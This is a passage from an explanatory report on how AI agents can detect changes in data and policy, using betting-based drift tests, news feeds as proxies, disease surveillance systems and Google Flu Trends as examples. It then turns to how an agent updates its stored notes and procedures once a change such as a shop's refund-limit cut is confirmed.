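All these tests are designed to compare two batches once. If the agent repeats the test every morning at the usual 5% level, it will get a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing changes. If it also tries several ways of comparing the messages and reports the most striking result, it will get false alarms even more often.

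### Betting against "no change"

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to keep changing what a monitor looks for while still controlling false alarms. A program bets play money against the claim that nothing has changed, and its winnings are the evidence for a change.

Before each message arrives, the program uses only the earlier messages to choose a scoring rule that it expects to give higher scores after the change. The rule might be a yes/no question, such as "Does the customer mention a 14-day limit?", with a score of 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the message arrives, the program's return *r* is the score of the message minus the average score of a calibration set, which is a sample of messages from before monitoring began. The money then grows or shrinks according to

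new total = (1 + old total) × (1 + r/2).

The extra dollar at every step is necessary because nobody knows when the change will come. A gambler who started with a single dollar long before the change would probably have lost most of it by the time the bets began to pay.

Suppose the program picks each question before seeing the next message and without using the calibration set. If nothing has changed, the new message then scores the same on average as the calibration set, whatever the question. The program's expected total therefore can't exceed the dollars it has put in, so an alarm set at $1,000 will take at least 1,000 messages, on average, to go off falsely.

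The researchers tested this on restaurant reviews. Each stream had 50 ordinary reviews followed by up to 300 from a pool in which the share mentioning the restaurant's ambiance was higher (88%, up from 52%). Every monitor had a calibration set of 30 reviews, and the betting programs placed no bets during the first 30 reviews of the stream.

Such a shift is easy to detect with the right question, in this case whether a review mentions ambiance. Start with a $1 stake and multiply it by 1.24 for each review that does and by 0.74 for each one that doesn't. At the new rate of 88%, the stake would typically grow to $1,000 in about 45 reviews. At the old rate, it would slowly shrink.

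But the programs weren't told what to look for. One had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, list the key phrases in each review. It grouped the phrases into topics, estimated which topics had changed in frequency and when, and had the model turn those topics into yes/no questions. It soon arrived at questions about ambiance. Two other programs searched for differences in the embeddings, and a fourth combined one of these with the language-model program.

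The language-model program had the shortest average delay. It was only slightly slower than a reference monitor that knew in advance how the embeddings would shift. The combined program came second. The programs that adapted were faster than those with a fixed measure, surprisingly even one that the researchers had designed to look for comments on ambiance. They had described the expected change in words and converted the description into an embedding, which evidently didn't match the real difference between the reviews very well. So a correct guess about what will change may not help much if the monitor measures it badly.

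The language-model program cost a median of $2.26 per stream, so it ran on only 30 streams, while most of the others ran on 100. Questions in plain words worked best when one or two recognisable things had changed, but the embeddings were faster at detecting a change in the whole structure of real clinical notes.

The guarantee also has a weakness, because it holds exactly only for an unlimited calibration set. With 30 reviews, the estimated normal rate may be wrong. If the true rate is 52% but the calibration set shows 43%, an ordinary sampling error, bets on ambiance would slowly make money even though nothing had changed. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that the average time between false alarms stayed above the target in nearly every setting, including those with a calibration set of 30. That average covers many calibration sets, however, and a shop that draws a bad one can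 still get false alarms more often than the target allows.

### A real shift that does no harm

None of these methods can show whether a change matters. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture and 30% of the messages are now about scratched tables. Any good test will soon detect this. If the agent decides 2% of cases wrongly for tables as well as for lamps, its error rate stays at 2% and the change requires no correction. If it gets 20% of the table cases wrong, its overall error rate rises to 7.4%. The messages look the same in both situations, so telling them apart requires comparing the agent's decisions with the correct ones.

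The shift in the clinical notes was an improvement. An AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, drafts notes of rheumatology appointments, and doctors correct the drafts. The supplier updated the system in February 2026 without giving details. Zhou and colleagues compared the doctors' corrections in the 60 days before and after the update, and their programs detected the change. The language-model program produced yes-or-no questions, many of them about unnecessary content in the drafts or its removal. On average, the answer to these was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Many of the doctors said the drafts had become better organised and less wordy.

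Even here, the evidence is mixed. In one stream, the share of notes in which the doctor corrected or improved a diagnosis rose from 38% to 59%. The new drafts may have contained more mistakes about diagnoses, or doctors may have had more time for the details because they had less text to delete. The monitor can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers warn that a language model may pick out something that merely accompanies the real cause. An agent that responded to the alarm by restoring the old version would have undone an improvement.

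The opposite problem is concept drift that doesn't change the messages, as when the managers cut the limit from 60 days to 14 without telling customers. A test that uses only the messages will then raise alarms exactly as often as before, however many messages it has. Unlabelled data, meaning inputs without the right answers, therefore can't confirm that a shift is harmful or rule out that a harmful one has happened.

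The agent needs labels, which are usually harder to get than messages. If finance reviewed only one refund in ten, a CUSUM with a threshold of 7 would still need about 90 reviews, but collecting them would take 90 days instead of nine. An alarm from the messages can help the shop decide which cases to review first. For example, if table claims have suddenly become common, the shop will find out much sooner whether the agent handles them badly if it reviews 20 table claims than if it reviews 20 claims picked at random. But the shop should keep some random reviews, because if a change leaves no trace in the messages, the shop will have no reason to pick one case over another.

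### Two hundred sources at once

A false alarm rate that is fine for one source can be a nuisance when an agent watches many. If an agent watches 200 sources and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, it gets two false alarms a day on average, and only 13% of days have none.

For a given detector that catches every change, the share of alarms that are real depends on how often the sources change. If each source changes once every 200 days, there is about one real change a day, and a third of the alarms are real. If each changes once every 2,000 days, only one alarm in 21 is real.

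Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but slows every detection. To go from two false alarms a day to one every ten days, each source must produce one-twentieth as many. For a CUSUM like the one for refunds, this adds (ln 20)/0.0703, or about 43 observations, to every detection delay. Whether the slower detection is worth it depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it only opens the page that triggered the alarm, two false alarms a day cost $1, while opening all 200 pages daily would cost $100.

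These calculations hold even if the sources aren't independent, but false alarms may well come in groups. A big sale could change the number of orders, delivery times and complaints on the same day, setting off thirty alarms with one cause. The agent should first look for a shared cause, and not treat the alarms as thirty independent pieces of evidence that the shop's policies have changed.

### Outliers, seasons and other hard cases

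Suppose one customer makes four false claims in a day, and finance rejects them all. Each rejection adds 1.10 to the sum, for a total of 4.39, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 4. Adding them up assumes they are four independent pieces of evidence, though they are closer to one. Counting at most one rejection per customer per day would prevent this alarm. With a threshold of 7, the agent could wait, since about 40 acceptances would bring the sum back to zero.

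Seasonal changes can cause false alarms. After Christmas, people return unwanted presents, and finance may reject 10% of refunds throughout January even though the policy hasn't changed. In this example, the sum tends to rise if the rate stays above 9.2%, so the alarm will probably sound eventually. Comparing this January with last January instead of December would avoid the false alarm, but a new shop has no data from last January, and even an old one may have only two or three Januaries to compare.

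Gradual drift causes the reverse problem. If customers slowly become less honest and the share of rejected refunds rises from 5% by one percentage point a month, the sum won't tend upwards until the fifth month. An agent that updates its idea of the normal rate every month may never raise an alarm, because each month looks much like the one before. It should therefore keep an old baseline as well as a recent one, although comparisons with the old baseline will also keep triggering alarms about harmless changes that happened long ago.

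A change may also reverse before the agent has enough evidence to detect it. Suppose the managers try the 14-day limit for a weekend and then go back to 60 days. Twenty refunds under the shorter limit would raise the sum by only 1.4 on average, so the agent would probably not notice. If it did raise an alarm, it might open the page on Monday, find the old limit and conclude that the alarm was false. The page's version history, if there is one, would show the temporary change, which matters for any customer who asked for a refund that weekend.

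The hardest changes to interpret are those the agent has caused. Suppose it becomes stricter and stops paying doubtful claims. Finance reviews only the refunds the agent pays, so it rejects a smaller share of them, even though customers and policy haven't changed. Or suppose the agent wrongly tells a few customers that the limit is 14 days. When they repeat this in their messages, the agent takes it as a sign that the limit has changed. With a record of its own changes and statements, the agent could check whether it caused a change before looking for other causes. If it can also handle a small random share of cases the old way, comparing the two groups would show the effect of the new way, because an outside change would affect both.

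The monitor can change as well. Zhou and colleagues point out that their guarantee fails if the language model that answers the yes/no questions starts answering differently, and that providers may switch versions without notice. The alarm would then signal a change in the customers' messages when only the model had changed. Comparing the current model's answers for the old messages with the original answers would expose this.

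### Why an alarm should trigger a check

In most of these cases, an alarm is reasonable given the data, but acting on it as if it were proof is harmful. A CUSUM can flag a possible change after ninety reviews, but the agent can find the new limit only on the policy page.

A check also changes which threshold is best. Suppose an update based on a false alarm would cost the shop $300 in wrongly refused refunds and the work of fixing the mistake. An agent that updated its rules as soon as the alarm sounded, without checking, would need a threshold of about 5 to keep such mistakes rare. The agent would then take about six days to detect each change, and the total cost would be around $4 a day, even if it guessed the new limit correctly.

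If the alarm only triggers a $0.50 check, the lowest threshold in the table is the best choice in this example. At that threshold, the agent opens the page after every rejection. It makes about one unnecessary check every two days, finds a real change after about 16 hours, and costs the shop $0.70 a day, compared with $0.81 for checking on a fixed schedule. Nearly all of its alarms are false when the policy rarely changes, which would be very poor by the usual standards of statistics, but each false alarm costs only $0.50. This approach depends on finance reviewing refunds promptly, so it makes sense to add an occasional scheduled check in case the reviews stop.

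The running sum is still useful for changes that the page doesn't show. After each check that finds the limit unchanged, the agent can keep adding up the rejections. If the sum reaches 7 and the page still shows 60 days, customers may have become less honest, finance may have become stricter, or the managers may have agreed on a new limit and forgotten to update the page. At ten refunds a day, chance alone would produce such an alarm about once in eight years, so the agent has good reason to ask somebody in finance what has changed.

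## News feeds and other indirect signs of change

A rejected refund is a late sign that the policy has changed, because the agent has already paid the money. The agent could learn about the new 14-day limit sooner from an article on a retail news site. The article is only a proxy, since the journalist may be wrong, but proxies are still worth watching alongside the policy page.

The page may be slow to change, expensive to consult or closed to the agent. Sometimes the agent doesn't know there is anything to look up. The safari agent that never thought of a drought might have read about one in the regional news, so a news feed can prompt checks that nobody put on a checklist. News can also come before the data changes. If the managers announce on Monday that the limit will change on Friday, the agent can prepare before any refund goes wrong.

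### Four properties of a proxy

A proxy's value depends on how early it signals a change, how many changes it catches, how often it reports a false one, and how stable its link is to the fact it stands in for.

Lead time is how much sooner an agent learns of a change from the proxy than it would otherwise. An article published two days after a policy change gives no lead time to an agent that reads the policy page every day, but it gives a long lead time to one that would otherwise learn of the change from the monthly accounts.

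Coverage is the share of changes that produce a sign. Retail journalists may write about a large chain's refund limit but not about its delivery charges, so the same feed can cover one fact well and another not at all.

False reports are signs of change that appear when nothing relevant has changed. They include honest mistakes, old articles that resurface and articles about another shop with a similar name. Seedat and colleagues describe an agent that looks up a restaurant online and has to sort useful information from AI-generated spam, biased reviews and outdated pages.

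A link is stable if the first three properties stay the same. An agent can estimate those properties only from past cases, and the estimates become misleading if the news site replaces its reporters or customers start using different words.

### What one headline is worth

Suppose the refund policy changes on 1 day in 30. A headline announcing a new policy appears on 90% of the days when the policy changes and on 5% of the other days. The agent read the page yesterday and sees such a headline today.

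Over 600 days, the policy changes on 20, and the site runs a headline reporting a change on 18 of those. It also runs one on 29 of the 580 days without a change. Only 18 of the 47 headlines, or 38%, are therefore correct. Most are false because days without a change are so much more common, even though the site reports 90% of changes and is wrong on only 5% of the days without one.

Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result. The odds of a change are 1 to 29 before the headline. The headline is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely on a day with a change as on a day without one, so the odds become 18 to 29, a probability of 38%.

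Fewer false reports would help much more than better coverage. If the site reported every change, the figure would rise only from 38% to 41%. If false headlines appeared on 1% of ordinary days instead of 5%, the figure would rise to 76%.

A second headline multiplies the odds by 18 again if it is independent of the first, meaning that once we know whether the policy has changed, seeing one headline doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. The odds then become 324 to 29, a probability of 92%. But if the second site automatically reprints whatever the first publishes, its headline would have appeared whether or not the first was right, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 38%.

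Many real cases lie between pure copying and independent reporting. Suppose the second site reprints the first site's headline 80% of the time and otherwise does its own reporting, which is as reliable as the first site's. If the first site reports a change, the second also reports one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.98 if the policy has changed, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 if it hasn't. The second headline therefore raises the odds of a change by a factor of only 1.21.

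| What the agent sees today | Probability that the policy has changed |
|---|---|
| No headline | 0.4% |
| One headline | 38% |
| One headline and a copy of it | 38% |
| One headline and another that is probably a copy | 43% |
| Two independent headlines | 92% |
| Three independent headlines | 99.5% |

An agent that uses the number of headlines as evidence of a change will be overconfident unless it finds out where each story came from. Identical sentences or the same quoted spokesperson suggest a common origin. Reports by two journalists who have never read each other's work still aren't independent if both journalists misread the same press release.

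Copies are common. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) started with 31,796 influenza reports for 24 countries from HealthMap, a system that collects news about disease outbreaks. They removed 9,012 of these (28%) as duplicates. They recognised duplicates by an identification number, so two newspapers' versions of the same story probably remained. HealthMap also supplies data to EIOS, a larger system that the World Health Organization (WHO) helps to run, so an alert in both may come from a single article.

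### When to check and when to do more

One headline is enough to justify a check. If the chance of a change is 38% and missing it would lose $20, the expected loss from not checking is $7.66, about 15 times the cost of opening the page.

A news feed saves more money on days without a headline. Without the feed, an agent that read the page yesterday faces a 3.3% chance of a change and an expected loss of 67 cents, so a 50-cent check is worthwhile. If the agent watches the news and sees no headline, the chance falls to 0.4% and the expected loss to 7 cents, so it can skip the check.

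Suppose the feed is free and headlines appear as soon as the policy changes. The agent could open the page after every headline, and also about every four days to catch changes that get no headline. This would cost about 30 cents a day, including losses from the old policy, compared with 81 cents for scheduled checks alone. If the headlines came a day late, the cost would rise to about 82 cents, and using the feed this way would save nothing.

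Updating the rule based on headlines alone is harder to justify. After two independent headlines, there is still an 8% chance that nothing has changed. A wrong update costs $300, so the expected loss from updating is about $25. Reading the page costs 50 cents and also shows the exact limit and starting date, which a headline may leave out.

If the page is down for a day, the agent has to compare that loss with the cost of following a rule that is probably out of date. With probability *p* of a change, keeping the old rule for the day costs 20*p* dollars on average and updating costs 300(1 − *p*). Updating is better only if *p* is above 94%, so two independent headlines aren't quite enough, but three are. A step that is easy to reverse needs much less evidence. If delaying refunds until the page is back would cost $3 in annoyed customers, a 15% chance of a change would justify it, so one headline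 is enough. (All of this assumes honest mistakes, since anyone who can plant one false story can probably plant three.)

Some questions have no authoritative source to check. Nobody can look up tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, so a forecaster has to judge from the news itself how much to change the forecast.

### Disease surveillance from news

Public health agencies probably have the most experience detecting changes through news. Laboratory results can arrive late and cover only a few diseases, so the agencies also look for signs of outbreaks in news articles and other online texts. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) gathers these texts, removes duplicates and lets users filter them by source, topic, place and language.

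*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, used the system in 2023. Each weekday morning, the officer on duty screened new articles from 56 chosen sources, selected events that met at least one of five criteria, such as a risk of international spread, and then verified them with official sources. All the officers met daily to decide which events to report. An article thus triggered a check but wasn't enough on its own for an event to be reported. The checking and the meeting added some delay.

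For two weeks in July, an evaluator also screened a much larger set of more than 1,000 sources. The institute reported 20 events in that time.

| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Reported events found on the day of screening | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reported events found per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The larger set contained one more event, and its median detection was half a day earlier. At ten seconds an article, reading the extra 34,408 articles would take about 96 hours. A language model could read them at much lower cost, but the institute would still have to verify anything it picked out. The four events missing from both sets came from restricted official channels, so adding more news sources might not have revealed them.

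With only 20 events, the true coverage of the smaller set could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 88%. It could also be lower, because the 20 include only events that the institute found. The figures also don't measure how many articles were false. Most were irrelevant, and the researchers defined a measure for the share of hoaxes but didn't include it in the seven attributes they evaluated.

Only 35 of the 56 sources were still active in December. EIOS had marked five of the others as inactive, but the remaining 16 were unmarked and had supplied nothing since at least July. Such unmarked failures are dangerous for an agent that skips checks when the news is quiet. If its feed has stopped working, the chance of a change on a day without headlines is still 3.3%, not the 0.4% it would be with a working feed.

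Other evaluations measured lead time. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Korea's disease control agency identified 425 events from 99,945 articles in EIOS between June and October 2023. The agency found eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* compared seven systems on outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in people and animals. Each system detected between 38% and 72% of the events, but together they detected 93%, on average 10.2 days before the official international reports. Combining sources can therefore greatly improve coverage even if they partly copy each other, but it may also bring in more false reports.

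Ganser and colleagues got much worse results for seasonal flu. They counted the weekly influenza reports in HealthMap and EIOS, used a statistical method to find sudden rises, and compared these with laboratory-confirmed cases in 24 countries. The counts revealed 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%) at some point, but only 22 (9%) within two weeks of their start. In 15 of the countries, EIOS's alarms came on average after more than half of the outbreak had passed.

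The share of alarms that matched a real outbreak (which corresponds to the 38% for a headline) varied by country, from 9% to 100% for HealthMap and from 0% to 100% for EIOS. The extremes for EIOS mean little, because its data cover only about two years. HealthMap collected few reports in 12 countries where it didn't filter for news in the official language. An agent therefore can't assume a feed that works well in the United States will work as well in Thailand.

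The results for bird flu and seasonal flu are compatible. A human case of bird flu is rare, and journalists are likely to report it at once, while seasonal flu returns every year and builds up gradually. The tests also differ. Ganser and colleagues only counted articles, which they conclude may not be enough for timely detection, and an analyst who reads the articles might notice an outbreak before the number rises. Likewise, the news will probably help the refund agent more in detecting a sudden change of policy than a slow decline in customers' honesty.

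### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google estimated flu activity from people's searches. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* explains that Google was trying to estimate the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, as measured by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Google's estimates were available one to two weeks before the CDC's.

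According to *Social media*, a review of tools for outbreak surveillance, Google tested 50 million common queries and combined the 45 that best matched the CDC's past flu figures. The estimates were initially reported as 97% accurate. Choosing from so many candidates is risky because some will match by coincidence, and those may stop matching at any time, since nothing connects them to the flu. If one query in a million matched by coincidence, that would be 50 queries, more than the model used.

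*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two serious errors that Google Flu Trends made in the United States. In 2009, it failed to detect the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic. In the 2012–13 season, it overestimated flu-like illness appreciably and put the peak three weeks late. That delay was longer than the service's lead time over the CDC's figures, so people who waited for those figures would probably have recognised the peak sooner.

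*Social media* gives two explanations for the overestimates between 2011 and 2013. Prominent news coverage of flu led people to search for it, and the model couldn't distinguish searches about flu from those about illnesses with similar symptoms. Searches therefore rose without a matching rise in illness. Because news coverage can prompt searches, an agent that treated a burst of articles and a burst of searches as independent evidence would count the articles twice.

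Even a perfect estimate of flu-like illness would have been indirect, because such illness doesn't necessarily track infections with the influenza virus, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. An agent preparing for a shortage of flu vaccine would therefore be using searches to estimate symptoms, and symptoms to estimate infections.

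Google could repair the link only with data from the authoritative source. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) explains that Google updated the US model in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic. The new model estimated the second wave better. Google recalibrated it again after the 2012–13 flu season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

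*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's reputation for error is "probably misplaced", because the most cited study of its errors followed an unusual season in which the errors were much larger than before. This is a fair defence of the service's average performance, but early warnings matter most in unusual seasons, when a proxy fitted to ordinary years may be least reliable.

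The refund agent can test its proxy, because each check shows whether the headline was right. Suppose the news site starts running false headlines on 20% of ordinary days instead of 5%. The chance that a headline is right falls from 38% to 13%, so about 5 of the next 40 headlines will be right instead of the expected 15. Headlines will also appear nearly three times as often, which the agent may notice before it notices the drop in accuracy.

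The program that reads the proxy can also go out of date. *EventMapper* (2020) trained classifiers on social media posts about landslides from 2014 and found that they performed worse on posts from 2017 to 2019. One difficulty is that "landslide" can also mean an election result, and posts that use it this way return every October and November in the United States. *Concept Drift Adaptive Physical Event Detection for Social Media Streams* (2019) uses news articles, rainfall measurements and earthquake data to label new posts automatically, so that the classifier can be retrained without people reading millions of them.

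### Using news to predict concept drift

Driving software has to recognise pedestrians, and what pedestrians look like can change. In *Dynamic domain analysis for predicting concept drift in engineering AI-enabled software*, Shahzad, Barzamini and colleagues (2025) look for early signs of such changes in news and social media. Their framework identifies the words and visual features closely associated with a concept such as "pedestrian" and flags significant changes in them.

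The framework detected shifts around Halloween, when many people are out in costume, and around specific car accidents. Its accuracy varied when larger social events happened at the same time, presumably because those events dominated the news. The researchers also tried it on airplane incidents.

These tests show that texts and pictures about pedestrians change around certain events, but not that a deployed car would have made fewer mistakes with the warning. The researchers say only that it may be possible to foresee shifts before they affect such systems. Halloween is also an easy case because its date is known in advance.

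*Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) combines text with measurements to find lasting changes in the market for US government debt. A language model reads statements from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and proposes dates of possible changes, which must then pass a statistical test on market data. A separate program proposes dates from the market data, and the language model checks them against the text. The refund agent could do the same with headlines and finance's rejections, checking signs of change in either one against the other before contacting anyone in finance.

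### Correcting forecasts with news

In *From News to Forecast*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) used news to improve forecasts of Australian electricity demand, exchange rates, Californian traffic and the price of Bitcoin. The language model GPT-4 Turbo first selected news that might affect the quantity being forecast. The researchers then trained a second model to continue the series of numbers, given the selected articles and details such as the weather. GPT-4 Turbo next examined the forecasting errors, looked for relevant articles it had left out, and revised its selection rules, and the process repeated.

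The table compares the root mean squared error of four versions of the forecasting model, scaled so that the numbers-only version's error is 100. This measure gives large mistakes extra weight.

| | Electricity | Exchange rates | Traffic | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Descriptive text, no news | 100 | 95 | 98 | 87 |
| Descriptive text and unfiltered news | 121 | 106 | 107 | 90 |
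| Descriptive text and selected news | 83 | 83 | 93 | 82 |

Adding unfiltered news made every forecast worse than using the same text without news. Selected news improved all four forecasts, but for Bitcoin most of the gain came from the descriptive text. Traffic forecasts improved little because the data came from individual roads, while the articles were mostly regional or global and covered local events poorly. These results use the best round of article selection for each series, so they may overstate the method's benefit.

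A later comparison casts doubt on how well the result holds up. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CompEvo*, list the 2024 method with an error of 438 on electricity, compared with 280 in the original paper. The set-ups may differ, but in both papers the lowest error of any model that uses only numbers is 312. The news method therefore beats the best of these models in the original paper and loses to the best of them in the later one. (The two papers give the figure of 312 to different models, so one of them may contain a mistake.)

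In Feng and colleagues' own system, ten agents select news by different rules, and those with better past forecasts get more weight. Its electricity error on this measure was 354, also worse than 312, although its average absolute error was the lowest in the comparison. The trained system had a similar error, 333, on 100 samples from February and March 2026, which it couldn't have memorised. This test doesn't show how much the news contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't replace a test on a continuously updated news stream. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested a deployed agent that had to decide when to act on the news.

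Some forecasting systems hardly use the text they receive. In *Does Text Actually Help?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined two systems that combine text with numbers and found that the part that processes text gave nearly the same output whatever the text. They think this happens because past numbers usually predict the next ones well, so the system learns little from the text during training. They propose training the text part to predict only what the numbers alone get wrong. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that text didn't always improve forecasts across 14 tasks, and that it was more likely to help when it contained information the numbers didn't.

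News should therefore be most useful around a break with the past, when earlier numbers are a poor guide. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, gave trained forecasting models information about when a change had occurred. This improved forecasts of infectious disease, and of market volatility around Federal Reserve announcements, without any retraining. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, models also handled an old document much better once they knew when it had stopped applying. For the refund agent, the most useful part of an article may be the date the new limit takes effect, once the policy page has confirmed it.

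## What to update once a change is confirmed

On April 8, the refund agent opens the policy page and finds that the limit dropped from 60 days to 14 on April 4. It can correct the number in its notes immediately. But it may also have recorded deadlines for customers, drafted replies and saved a procedure for paying refunds, all based on the old limit.

The scope of an update is everything stored that has to change. The smallest scope is one value, such as a limit. A wider scope also includes whatever the agent inferred from that value. An update can also change learned procedures, which are steps the agent has saved for reuse, or the model's weights.

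### What falls and what stands

The policy page specifies whether the new limit applies only to purchases made on or after April 4 or to every request made on or after that date, regardless of purchase date.

| What the agent has stored | If the limit covers purchases from April 4 | If it covers all requests from April 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Note: customers have 60 days | Keep for earlier purchases, add 14 days for later ones | Keep for earlier requests, add 14 days for later ones |
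| Note: a lamp bought on March 21 can come back until May 20 | Stands | Change to April 4 |
| Draft reply: a chair bought on April 6 can come back until June 5 | Change to April 20 | Change to April 20 |
| Procedure: pay if the purchase is at most 60 days old | Choose the limit by purchase date | Replace 60 with 14 |
| Procedure: remind customers 45 days after a purchase that their time is running out | Send it earlier for new purchases | Send it earlier for all purchases |
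| Note: customers pay the return postage | Stands | Stands |
| Record: on March 10, the agent refunded a vase bought on January 20 | Stands | Stands |

The reminder is the easiest to miss because it doesn't contain the number 60, so a search for the old limit won't find it. If the agent misses it, customers would get the reminder a month too late. The agent could avoid this by recording, whenever it writes such a procedure, that the timing depends on the return limit. Otherwise, it has to work out the connection again when the limit changes.

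Even an agent that knows what has changed may edit the wrong things. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 new releases of 57 open-source projects. Each agent received the official list of changes and a set of skills (written procedures for using the software, some with scripts) that were correct for the old release. It had to correct the outdated lines and leave the rest alone. The median set had 92 outdated lines.

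The researchers scored the agents with

F1 = 2 × outdated lines changed / (all outdated lines + all lines changed),

which falls both when an agent misses outdated lines and when it changes sound ones. Suppose the new refund limit affects ten stored lines and the agent changes sixteen, including eight of those ten. It has found 80% of the outdated lines, but only half of its changes were needed, and its F1 is 16/26, or 62%.

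Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the six models, averaging 69.7%, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored lowest, averaging 29.9%. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines, while GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of them but on average changed almost three times as many lines as were outdated. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files to correct raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. The score counts harmless rewording as a mistake, which may make GPT-5.4's heavy editing look worse than it was.

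### Editing notes, replacing documents or retraining

The agent's operators can correct its memory, the documents it searches or the model itself.

| | Time to take effect | Cost | Undoing it | Risk to other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing memory | Seconds | A few model calls | Easy if the old entry remains | The agent may rewrite sound notes or miss dependent ones |
| Replacing a document | Minutes to hours | Low | Easy if the old version remains | Low, but notes based on the old document stay wrong |
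| Retraining | Hours to months | High, including new tests | Requires going back to the earlier model | Training can weaken unrelated knowledge and skills |

Retraining is a poor way to keep an agent's knowledge of a refund limit current. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new material, as potentially expensive and badly suited to knowledge that changes. Waiting for the provider's next model is even slower, and that model's knowledge may already be months old when it is released.

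Updating the model's weights is more useful for general knowledge that prompts an agent to look something up, as Phukan and colleagues proposed. To update the limit itself, the shop should replace the document and correct the notes, since changing one doesn't change the other.

### Why the old value should stay

Simply overwriting 60 days with 14 would delete a limit the agent still needs. If the new limit covers all requests from April 4, the agent needs the old one to answer a customer who wrote on April 2, and to explain why it refunded a 49-day-old vase in March. Keeping the old entry also makes the correction easy if the managers later return to 60 days or the agent has misread the page.

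A safer record has separate dates for when a rule applied and when the agent learned of it:

- 60 days, for requests up to April 3, read on March 2
- 14 days, for requests from April 4, read on April 8

The agent applied the wrong rule between April 4 and April 8, so the decisions it made between those dates need review. At one wrong refund a day, that is about four refunds, worth $80 in total. An agent that had stored only "14 days", without the dates, couldn't tell which decisions to review.

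End dates also help the model use the right entry, as Ahmed and colleagues found with outdated documents.

Saved procedures also need an edit history. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes "destructive-update drift", in which repeated edits overwrite useful parts of a procedure. Each edit may look reasonable to an agent that sees only the latest case. An edit log with links to earlier cases let the agent recover the purpose of older instructions. In one example, the agent kept a rule for tiered calculations separate from general coding advice that would otherwise have overwritten it.

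An agent that keeps old entries may find one and treat it as current. Its notes therefore need to mark which entries still apply, and a person or a system has to decide this each time new information arrives.

### Changes that nobody spells out

Deciding what to update is hardest when the new information doesn't mention the old belief. Chao and colleagues built their STALE test around such cases. Each of its 400 scenarios contains two remarks by a user, placed among up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In one scenario, the user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg, without saying that they have stopped cycling.

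The test puts three questions to the model about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- Noticing: does the user still cycle to work?
- Rejecting a false assumption: since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need?
- Acting unasked: how should the user get to work this week?

The model passes the last of these only if it accounts for the injury without a hint from the question. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the test's two types of conflict.

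| | Noticing | Rejecting | Acting unasked | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
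| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Every plain model did worst when the question assumed the outdated belief. When asked about the belief directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified it as outdated, but it still answered most questions that assumed the belief as if it were true. Customers often phrase questions this way. For example, an agent could answer "Since I have 60 days, where do I send the lamp?" with only an address, even if it would have given the right limit when asked.

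In one type of conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other type, the new remark changes something that the old belief depends on, as the broken leg does. The 45-day reminder at the refund desk is one such dependent belief. Gemini scored 64.3% overall on conflicts about the same fact and 46.0% on dependent beliefs.

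Another Gemini model graded the answers, which could favour its own family, but its verdicts agreed with human ones 95.8% of the time.

### Deciding when the news arrives

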